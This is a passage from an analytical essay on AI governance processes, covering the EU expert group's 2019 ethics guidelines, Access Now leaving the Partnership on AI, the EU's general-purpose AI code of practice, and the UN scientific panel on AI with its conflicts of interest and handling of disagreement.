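Pachl supported Metzinger's account, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had played down the risks of AI and made sure that "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to Klöver and Fanta. Digitaleurope's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) quoted her calling the result a "breakthrough" because it came from a very diverse group of stakeholders. An industry delegate was thus citing civil society's presence as a reason to trust a document that some of the group's civil society members considered too weak.

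Most of the detailed evidence comes from people who lost the argument, including Metzinger. He called the guidelines the best of their kind in the world, but he also described them as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in an article republished as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He accused companies of "ethics washing", or prolonging a debate about ethics to put off laws. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped him with some of the rejected text, shared his disappointment (Haggstrom, 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

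At least one deletion came from a dispute between academics over what was realistic, rather than from industry pressure. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including the possibility that AI could become so intelligent that it escaped human control. Floridi, also a member of this group, and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave if the section stayed in. The guidelines reduced it to a footnote recording that members disagreed. In both disputes, the desire for a text that everyone would sign gave an advantage to whoever objected most strongly.

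The guidelines were vague, but industry didn't control everything the group did. In June 2019 its second report recommended limits on surveillance and a ban on mass scoring of individuals, which a fully captured group would probably not have asked for. The report still contained many calls for "further study", according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019), and both Metzinger and Fanny Hidvegi, of the digital rights group Access Now, criticised how much the group had watered down. The group had also stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, and companies may also have benefited from the several extra months without new rules.

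### Which red lines became law

The Commission didn't have to follow the group's advice, and two of the group's ethicists complained in 2020 that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. However, the EU's 2024 AI Act was closer to Metzinger's list than the guidelines had been.

| Red line that Metzinger and Bergmann proposed | What the AI Act does |
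|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Bans it where the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life |
| Automatic identification by face | Bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
| AI that hides what it is | Requires companies to make clear that people are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Nothing, because the act doesn't cover military AI |

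The bans took effect in February 2025. Some go beyond the 2019 list after pressure from the European Parliament, including a ban on most uses of emotion recognition at work and in schools. The guidelines also influenced the act, which refers to the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The act's duties for high-risk systems cover several of these requirements, such as human oversight, transparency and good data management.

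In 2019, Metzinger predicted that only the next Commission could realistically draw red lines. He was largely right that drawing them would take an institution with legal power, although elected legislators did much of that work. The expert group contributed concepts that opponents could share, but the bans needed a majority that could outvote the people who disliked them.

### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

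While Hidvegi was still on the EU group, Access Now joined a second such body, the Partnership on AI. The non-profit, founded in 2016 by Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM, develops voluntary guidance for AI companies. It receives money from businesses but charges its civil society members nothing.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had learned from the conversations, but civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It also wrote that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. According to VentureBeat, more than half of the Partnership's 100 or so members were then non-profit, civic or human rights groups. Their majority evidently didn't give them influence over the companies'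 own products.

Access Now also gave a second reason in its letter, one less critical of the Partnership. It wanted a complete ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance, and it acknowledged that members with "radically differing views" could not produce documents to match its position. An organisation seeking a ban may do better lobbying governments than negotiating with the companies that sell the technology. Access Now said it would concentrate on places where it could achieve more, at a time when more governments were considering such bans.

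Company funding may explain why some civil society groups are timid, but it doesn't prove that a group will defer to industry, so what the group does still needs checking. Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) argues that groups funded by a company can hardly be expected to oppose its interests robustly. It also warns that inviting civil society can become a "box-ticking exercise" and that small organisations lack the resources to follow hundreds of initiatives. Access Now had received money from technology companies, as *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* points out, but it still criticised industry's dominance of the EU group and walked out of the Partnership.

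### What those who stayed in the Partnership think

*Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) gives an insider's account of two Partnership projects on images, video and audio made with AI. One advised Facebook on a competition to build software that detects deepfakes, and the other produced voluntary rules for companies that make or distribute such media. Leibowicz interviewed 13 people from participating organisations and 10 government officials who had not taken part.

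Interviewees thought the work had taught them something. One from industry was surprised to learn how limited watermarks are for identifying AI-made content. A media participant came away from the deepfake project believing it would be unethical to deploy the detectors at all. Many also wanted voluntary guidance to feed into later laws, and one official said it was very important for civil society and government to push the boundaries on what the rules should be.

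Interviewees were much less positive about how voluntary rules affect companies. One from industry found such commitments useful for understanding the motives of those who sign, but "not effective at motivating action of any kind". One official called them "all bogus". The study doesn't identify a product that a company changed at a civil society member's request, though it was not designed to trace such changes.

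Only three of the 23 interviewees came from civil society, compared with seven from industry. All 23 had taken part in the projects, so the study leaves out people who refused or gave up in frustration, much as the survey of rival scientists leaves out abandoned projects. Leibowicz works for the Partnership and led both projects, which the study discusses. That makes the criticisms of voluntary rules more convincing than the praise for collaboration.

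One civil society interviewee thought that the Partnership had a financial interest in keeping Facebook happy while staying just far enough away from it, because the Partnership would lose its purpose if it did too much for industry. If that is right, civil society groups have bargaining power because they can threaten to withdraw the credibility they lend. The threat is weak when only one group leaves. The Partnership survived Access Now's departure and now has more than 120 partners. The threat would probably be stronger if several groups agreed beforehand, and said publicly, what would make them leave.

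The experience of the Partnership and the EU group suggests that civil society members can influence how companies and officials understand a problem, and sometimes what becomes law. There is little sign that they change companies' behavior when the rules are voluntary. They lend credibility in either case, as Bonefeld-Dahl's praise for the EU group's diversity shows.

### Independent chairs write a code

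The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was backed by law. The AI Act requires companies that make models able to do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots, to document the models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The code explains how to meet these requirements. A company can refuse to sign it, but must then show in another way that it obeys the law.

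In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office named 13 independent experts to chair or help chair four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who worries about its risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups sent written comments and attended meetings, but the chairs decided what went into the text.

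The European Union's drafting bodies published drafts in November, December and March. The law had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final version. It appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the companies' duties began. Even with the delay, the process took less than ten months, while ICANN has spent years on access to domain owners' data.

The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that make the models. The AI Act gave some basis for this by letting the AI Office invite model providers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society and others "may support the process". The developers also know most about how their models work and would have to follow the rules. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the companies got privileged access while most other participants were limited to large online meetings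 where they had little chance to speak.

Companies complained as well. Many thought the drafts demanded more than the law did. A week before the final version came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the act for two years.

### What changed between the drafts

The sharpest dispute was over which risks every maker of a very powerful model would have to assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination. By the third, the chairs had moved it to a list of further risks that companies could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the law was meant to cover this risk and that the change made assessing it optional. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, withdrew from the process in March 2025 because the draft did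 too little to protect access to reliable information.

The final code requires companies to assess four specific risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over the AI

Companies must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide whether discrimination by their model is one of them. Loss of control, by contrast, had gained prominence since 2019, when the expert group put it in a footnote. AI had become far more capable by then, and several of the chairs had worked on its most serious dangers. The AI Office's choice of chairs may therefore have affected the list as much as the lobbying did, and choosing more specialists in discrimination might have changed it.

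The critics got some of what they wanted. Under the final code, companies are generally expected to let independent outside evaluators examine their most powerful models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. Many organisations representing authors, musicians and publishers were still dissatisfied, and said the copyright chapter did not give their members meaningful protection.

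### Who signed, and what enforcement adds

By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Kent Walker, who had announced Google's short-lived council six years earlier, announced that Google would sign, but warned that the act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

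Meta's refusal resembles the advertisers' withdrawal from the Do Not Track talks, but it achieved less because Meta still has to obey the AI Act. The Commission has said that companies that do not sign the code may receive more requests for information about how they comply with the Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. How the Commission uses these powers will be a better test of the code than the list of signatures, particularly if a company that signed turns out to have assessed a serious risk badly.

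### Chairs instead of opponents' votes

Independent chairs prevent deadlock because no participant can block the text. They can also write clearer rules than a group that needs everyone's agreement. The 2019 guidelines and the 2025 code both covered dangers that members disagreed about, but only the code specifies which ones companies must assess.

The weakness of the EU's drafting bodies is that the struggle over the rules becomes harder to see. Each side now has a reason to influence who becomes a chair and who gets to speak to the chairs in private. Companies also keep some bargaining power without a vote, since a code that none of them signs would embarrass the Commission. The chairs had to consider this whenever a large developer called a draft unworkable. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the chairs weakened a rule because the developer had a good argument or because they feared that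 it wouldn't sign.

The EU had two protections that the working group on web tracking lacked. First, if the code had not been ready in time or had proved inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself, so companies couldn't simply wait for the talks to fail. Second, although the chairs of the EU code wrote their own drafts, as Peter Swire did in the tracking talks, the Commission and a board of national officials had to decide whether the result was adequate.

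Chairs have more technical knowledge than a citizens' assembly and can work faster, but they have opinions and careers in the field and aren't chosen by lot. On the imaginary release board, a chair could write the rule on how long hospitals get to repair their systems before a powerful model comes out. If the developer privately told the chair that a two-month delay was technically unnecessary, the hospital network would need to see that claim in writing before the chair decided, so that its security staff could challenge it.

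## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The job of the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to summarise each year what researchers know about AI's opportunities, risks and effects, for governments that want different things from the technology. Unlike the chairs of the EU code, who wrote rules for companies, they may not write or recommend rules. The UN chose the members as individual experts, not delegates, but they include nationals of rival states and employees of companies whose products they assess. The panel therefore faces some of the same conflicts as a body of delegates with opposed interests.

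### Forty members out of 2,600 applicants

UN member states created the panel by consensus in August 2025 through the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Secretary-General António Guterres then invited applications for the posts, which are unpaid and last three years, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Three UN bodies with an interest in AI reviewed the applicants, the Inquirer reported. Guterres had to balance expertise, region and gender, consider governments' nominees, and pick at most two people of any one nationality, according to the UN's *FAQ*.

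On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a country could vote against one candidate only by voting against all 40.

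The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March. Bengio had also helped chair the work on the EU code, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists two Americans, two Chinese and one national each of Russia, Iran and Israel. Nationality is a poor guide to where members work, though. Hoda Heidari, the Iranian member, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pennsylvania, and at least eight of the 40 hold posts at American universities. Four have their main jobs at large US technology companies:

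- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya
- Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, and also a Stanford professor

These four count as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian under the nationality limit. The UN General Assembly also allowed no more than two members with the same affiliation, so no single company could fill the panel. But that rule doesn't cap the total number of members from the technology industry.

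Meta can't tell Nickel how to vote on a draft, but Nickel still has a reason not to embarrass the company. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke questions whether the panel can stay free of undue influence from technology companies, and notes that some of the four employers have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. In the panel's favour, people who work at these companies know things about AI development that outsiders don't.

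### Three objections

The United States objected mainly to the panel's existence. Its delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said the organisation should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

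Changing the panel's membership could not have answered the first complaint. The complaint about transparency has some merit, because only one applicant in 65 got a place, and criteria such as "outstanding expertise" don't explain why the rest were rejected. The fear of foreign control is less justified, since governments have no power over what the panel writes.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate said that his role in managing a leading state-owned bank raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The UN lists him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, which is a narrower job, and as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. The delegate may have exaggerated Neznamov's importance at the bank, but Neznamov does work for a state-owned company with a stake in AI. The same reasoning would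 count against the panel members who work for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Salesforce.

Developing countries wanted governments to have more influence over the panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 of them in the negotiations, writes that they asked for a channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and working methods, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed the channel. The bloc's position makes sense, because its members control little of the AI industry but hold more than two-thirds of the seats in the General Assembly. Nearly everyone in the negotiations agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but the final rules let employees of those companies join.

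### Who approves the text

The best-known model for such a panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists assess the evidence and write its long reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. An oil exporter and a low-lying island state can each hold up a sentence until it accepts the wording, so opponents have to agree on how the summary describes the evidence.

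A government that has approved every line can't easily dismiss the summary later, just as Indonesia found it hard to disown the report of its joint commission with Timor-Leste. But approval takes time and leads to bargaining over wording. Oweke writes that the IPCC's reporting cycle takes six to seven years, much of it spent reviewing drafts, and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. At a United Nations briefing on 1 July, Bengio said that people who had seen the "political wrangling" over the climate summary had advised the AI panel to keep science and policy separate.

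Before the negotiations ended, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, published by an Oxford University research group. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the main report. Nobody could join while working for a government or a company, or while earning significant consulting fees from one, although former employees could. An industry council and a civil society council would each meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on their draft. A third council, of 40 member states, would approve the final report.

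| | UN panel on AI | Climate panel | Oxford proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on experts' interests | Members disclose them to the UN | Members disclose them in confidence to a standing committee | No current ties to industry or government on the main committee |
| Who can change the experts' text | Nobody outside the panel | Governments, line by line in the summary | The council of states, by a two-thirds vote |
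| What one unhappy government can do | Criticise the report from outside | Hold up a sentence in the summary | Add a footnote of dissent, if it sits on the council |
| Time between main reports | One year | Six to seven years | One year |

If all 40 states on the Oxford council voted, changing a sentence would take 27 votes, so any 14 states could protect the experts' wording. But approving the whole report would also take 27 votes, so any 14 states could block it too. Morse and colleagues make the experts' text the default, which would solve the problem if it let the experts publish after a failed final vote, but the proposal is unclear on this.

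The Oxford rule on outside ties would have kept all four technology company employees off the main committee. It would also have excluded Neznamov without a debate about Russia. The committee would lose some inside knowledge, but each of four working groups could include up to three specialists with industry ties, who would help collect the evidence without controlling the final report.

The companies would have less power to dissent than the states. A single government could add a footnote, but the industry council could add one only if all its members agreed. Since the council would include both large developers and the smaller firms that use their models, any footnote would probably have to be about something that hurt them all.

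### "The minimum we all agree on"

The General Assembly asked the panel to document disagreements as well as consensus, but it didn't say how. The AI panel has to write its own procedures, whereas an assembly of governments sets those of the climate panel. Before the members met, the British delegate urged them to agree on how to handle disagreements and to publish the rules.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls its first report a "broad consensus" and says no member is expected to endorse every point. It doesn't identify which points were disputed, or by whom. A week after publication, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden wrote in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had smoothed over disagreement instead of showing it. They asked the panel to explain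 how it treats minority positions and how much agreement counts as consensus. Until it does, a member who objects to a finding has no guaranteed right to a minority report.

Ressa gave a different account at the July briefing. She called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and the floor of the panel's concern rather than the ceiling, because contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. Her description is hard to reconcile with the panel's disclaimer, since a text that everyone fully agreed on would not need one. It also depends on negotiation having removed only the more alarming claims, but a member who thought a risk exaggerated would have had to compromise too.

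Tucker and colleagues suspect that the report gives too much space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harm that existing systems do. They point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they don't question those members' integrity. They object that readers can't tell whether the panel weighed the topics carefully or simply reflected who was on it.

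### What the panel wrote about jobs

The panel's treatment of employment shows the difficulty most clearly. The panel cites a US study that found a relative fall in employment of about 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It also cites Danish research that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

In one chapter the panel calls this contrast evidence that "the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments", which a union could cite to argue for stronger labour laws. In another it writes that the studies so far don't support "a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects", which an employers' association could cite to argue for waiting.

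The second sentence is safer. The American figure covers young people in particular occupations, while the panel describes the Danish results as macroeconomic, so the studies may differ because they looked at different groups of workers. National institutions could still explain part of the gap, but the comparison can't show that they do. Perhaps some members made this point and lost, or different people wrote the two chapters, but readers have no way to find out.

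At the briefing, Bengio also said that when economists reach different conclusions about AI, it is typically because they expect the technology to develop differently. The panel had written almost the opposite in a footnote. It described a large forecasting exercise in which experts disagreed widely even when they assumed the same progress in AI, and concluded that the debate is about "how labour markets absorb AI".

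If Bengio is right, better tests of AI models would settle much of the argument about jobs, but if the footnote is right, governments need better data on hiring and wages. A short signed note from each side would have been more useful to them than a consensus that contains both views.

### Who pays, and who has to declare it

Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations when the report came out. Other scientific bodies do more. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a public database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to have such a committee, with rules on when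 members must stand aside.

The panel names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as a private fund rooted in technology wealth. The list includes no amounts or conditions. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, has also received Omidyar money, and one of the five critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Their article discloses both facts at the end, and they ask the panel for roughly the same kind of disclosure.

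The question became more pressing on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel's donor list confirms that it accepts private money linked to the technology industry, but not that this money is connected to either company. The short biographies on the UN's website contain little information about who funds the members' research. The UN could settle the matter by publishing the declarations it already requires.

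Even a confirmed conflict of interest would not prove that AI companies had captured the panel, and its report doesn't seem to favour them. The panel warns that power over AI is concentrated in a few firms, and that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill" because companies design most of the tests of their own models. But influence over which topics receive attention would be much harder to detect than softened wording.

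Governments also worried about influence from within the UN, whose agencies compete for money and for control of AI policy. Oweke writes that member states did not want the UN's digital office to run the panel's secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. As a safeguard, the people who help edit the panel's report answer to the panel on content, and the UN can't review or veto the findings.

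### Geneva and the American vote

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. Every country, as well as companies, academics and civil society groups, could attend the dialogue. The UN intended the report as a common starting point, but delegates had little time to study it. The report's web page offered the full text in English and French, but only a summary in the UN's other four official languages.

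Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", when states would take over from the scientists. But the Geneva dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce anything, so neither it nor the panel could oblige a government to act. The clearest sign of how governments used the panel is Bengio's account of an earlier meeting with the General Assembly, on 19 June, where member states asked him and Ressa many questions about the concentration of power over AI and their own dependence on foreign systems. There is no good public evidence that any government later changed a policy because of the report.

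The panel has worked despite American opposition, and two of its members are American, but the opposition probably limited what its findings could achieve. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, so decisions made in Washington matter more than those of most of the 117 governments that voted yes. In June, for example, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, then lifted the order after 18 days. When a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to check such models before release, both co-chairs replied that making recommendations was not their job.

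The effect of the American vote is hard to separate from the effect of that mandate. A panel that can't recommend anything might have had little influence on US policy even with US support. Ressa argued that the report is usable in both Washington and Beijing because it avoids recommendations. That may be true, but the lack of recommendations also makes it easy for governments to praise the report and ignore it.

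Technology companies gained another way to reach governments. Common Dreams reported that a separate commission, convened by the UN and its telecommunications agency, was due to meet in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the dialogue ended. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, co-chairs it with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, and the members include Amazon's chief executive. Executives on this commission can put their arguments directly to heads of state, whereas the industry council in the Oxford proposal would have put companies' arguments to scientists, who could check them.

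The panel's next annual report is due for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The members wrote the first report in about six weeks, which partly excuses them for not reporting who disagreed with what. They have much longer to prepare the second, and to publish the rules on disagreement that the British delegate had requested before the panel's first meeting.
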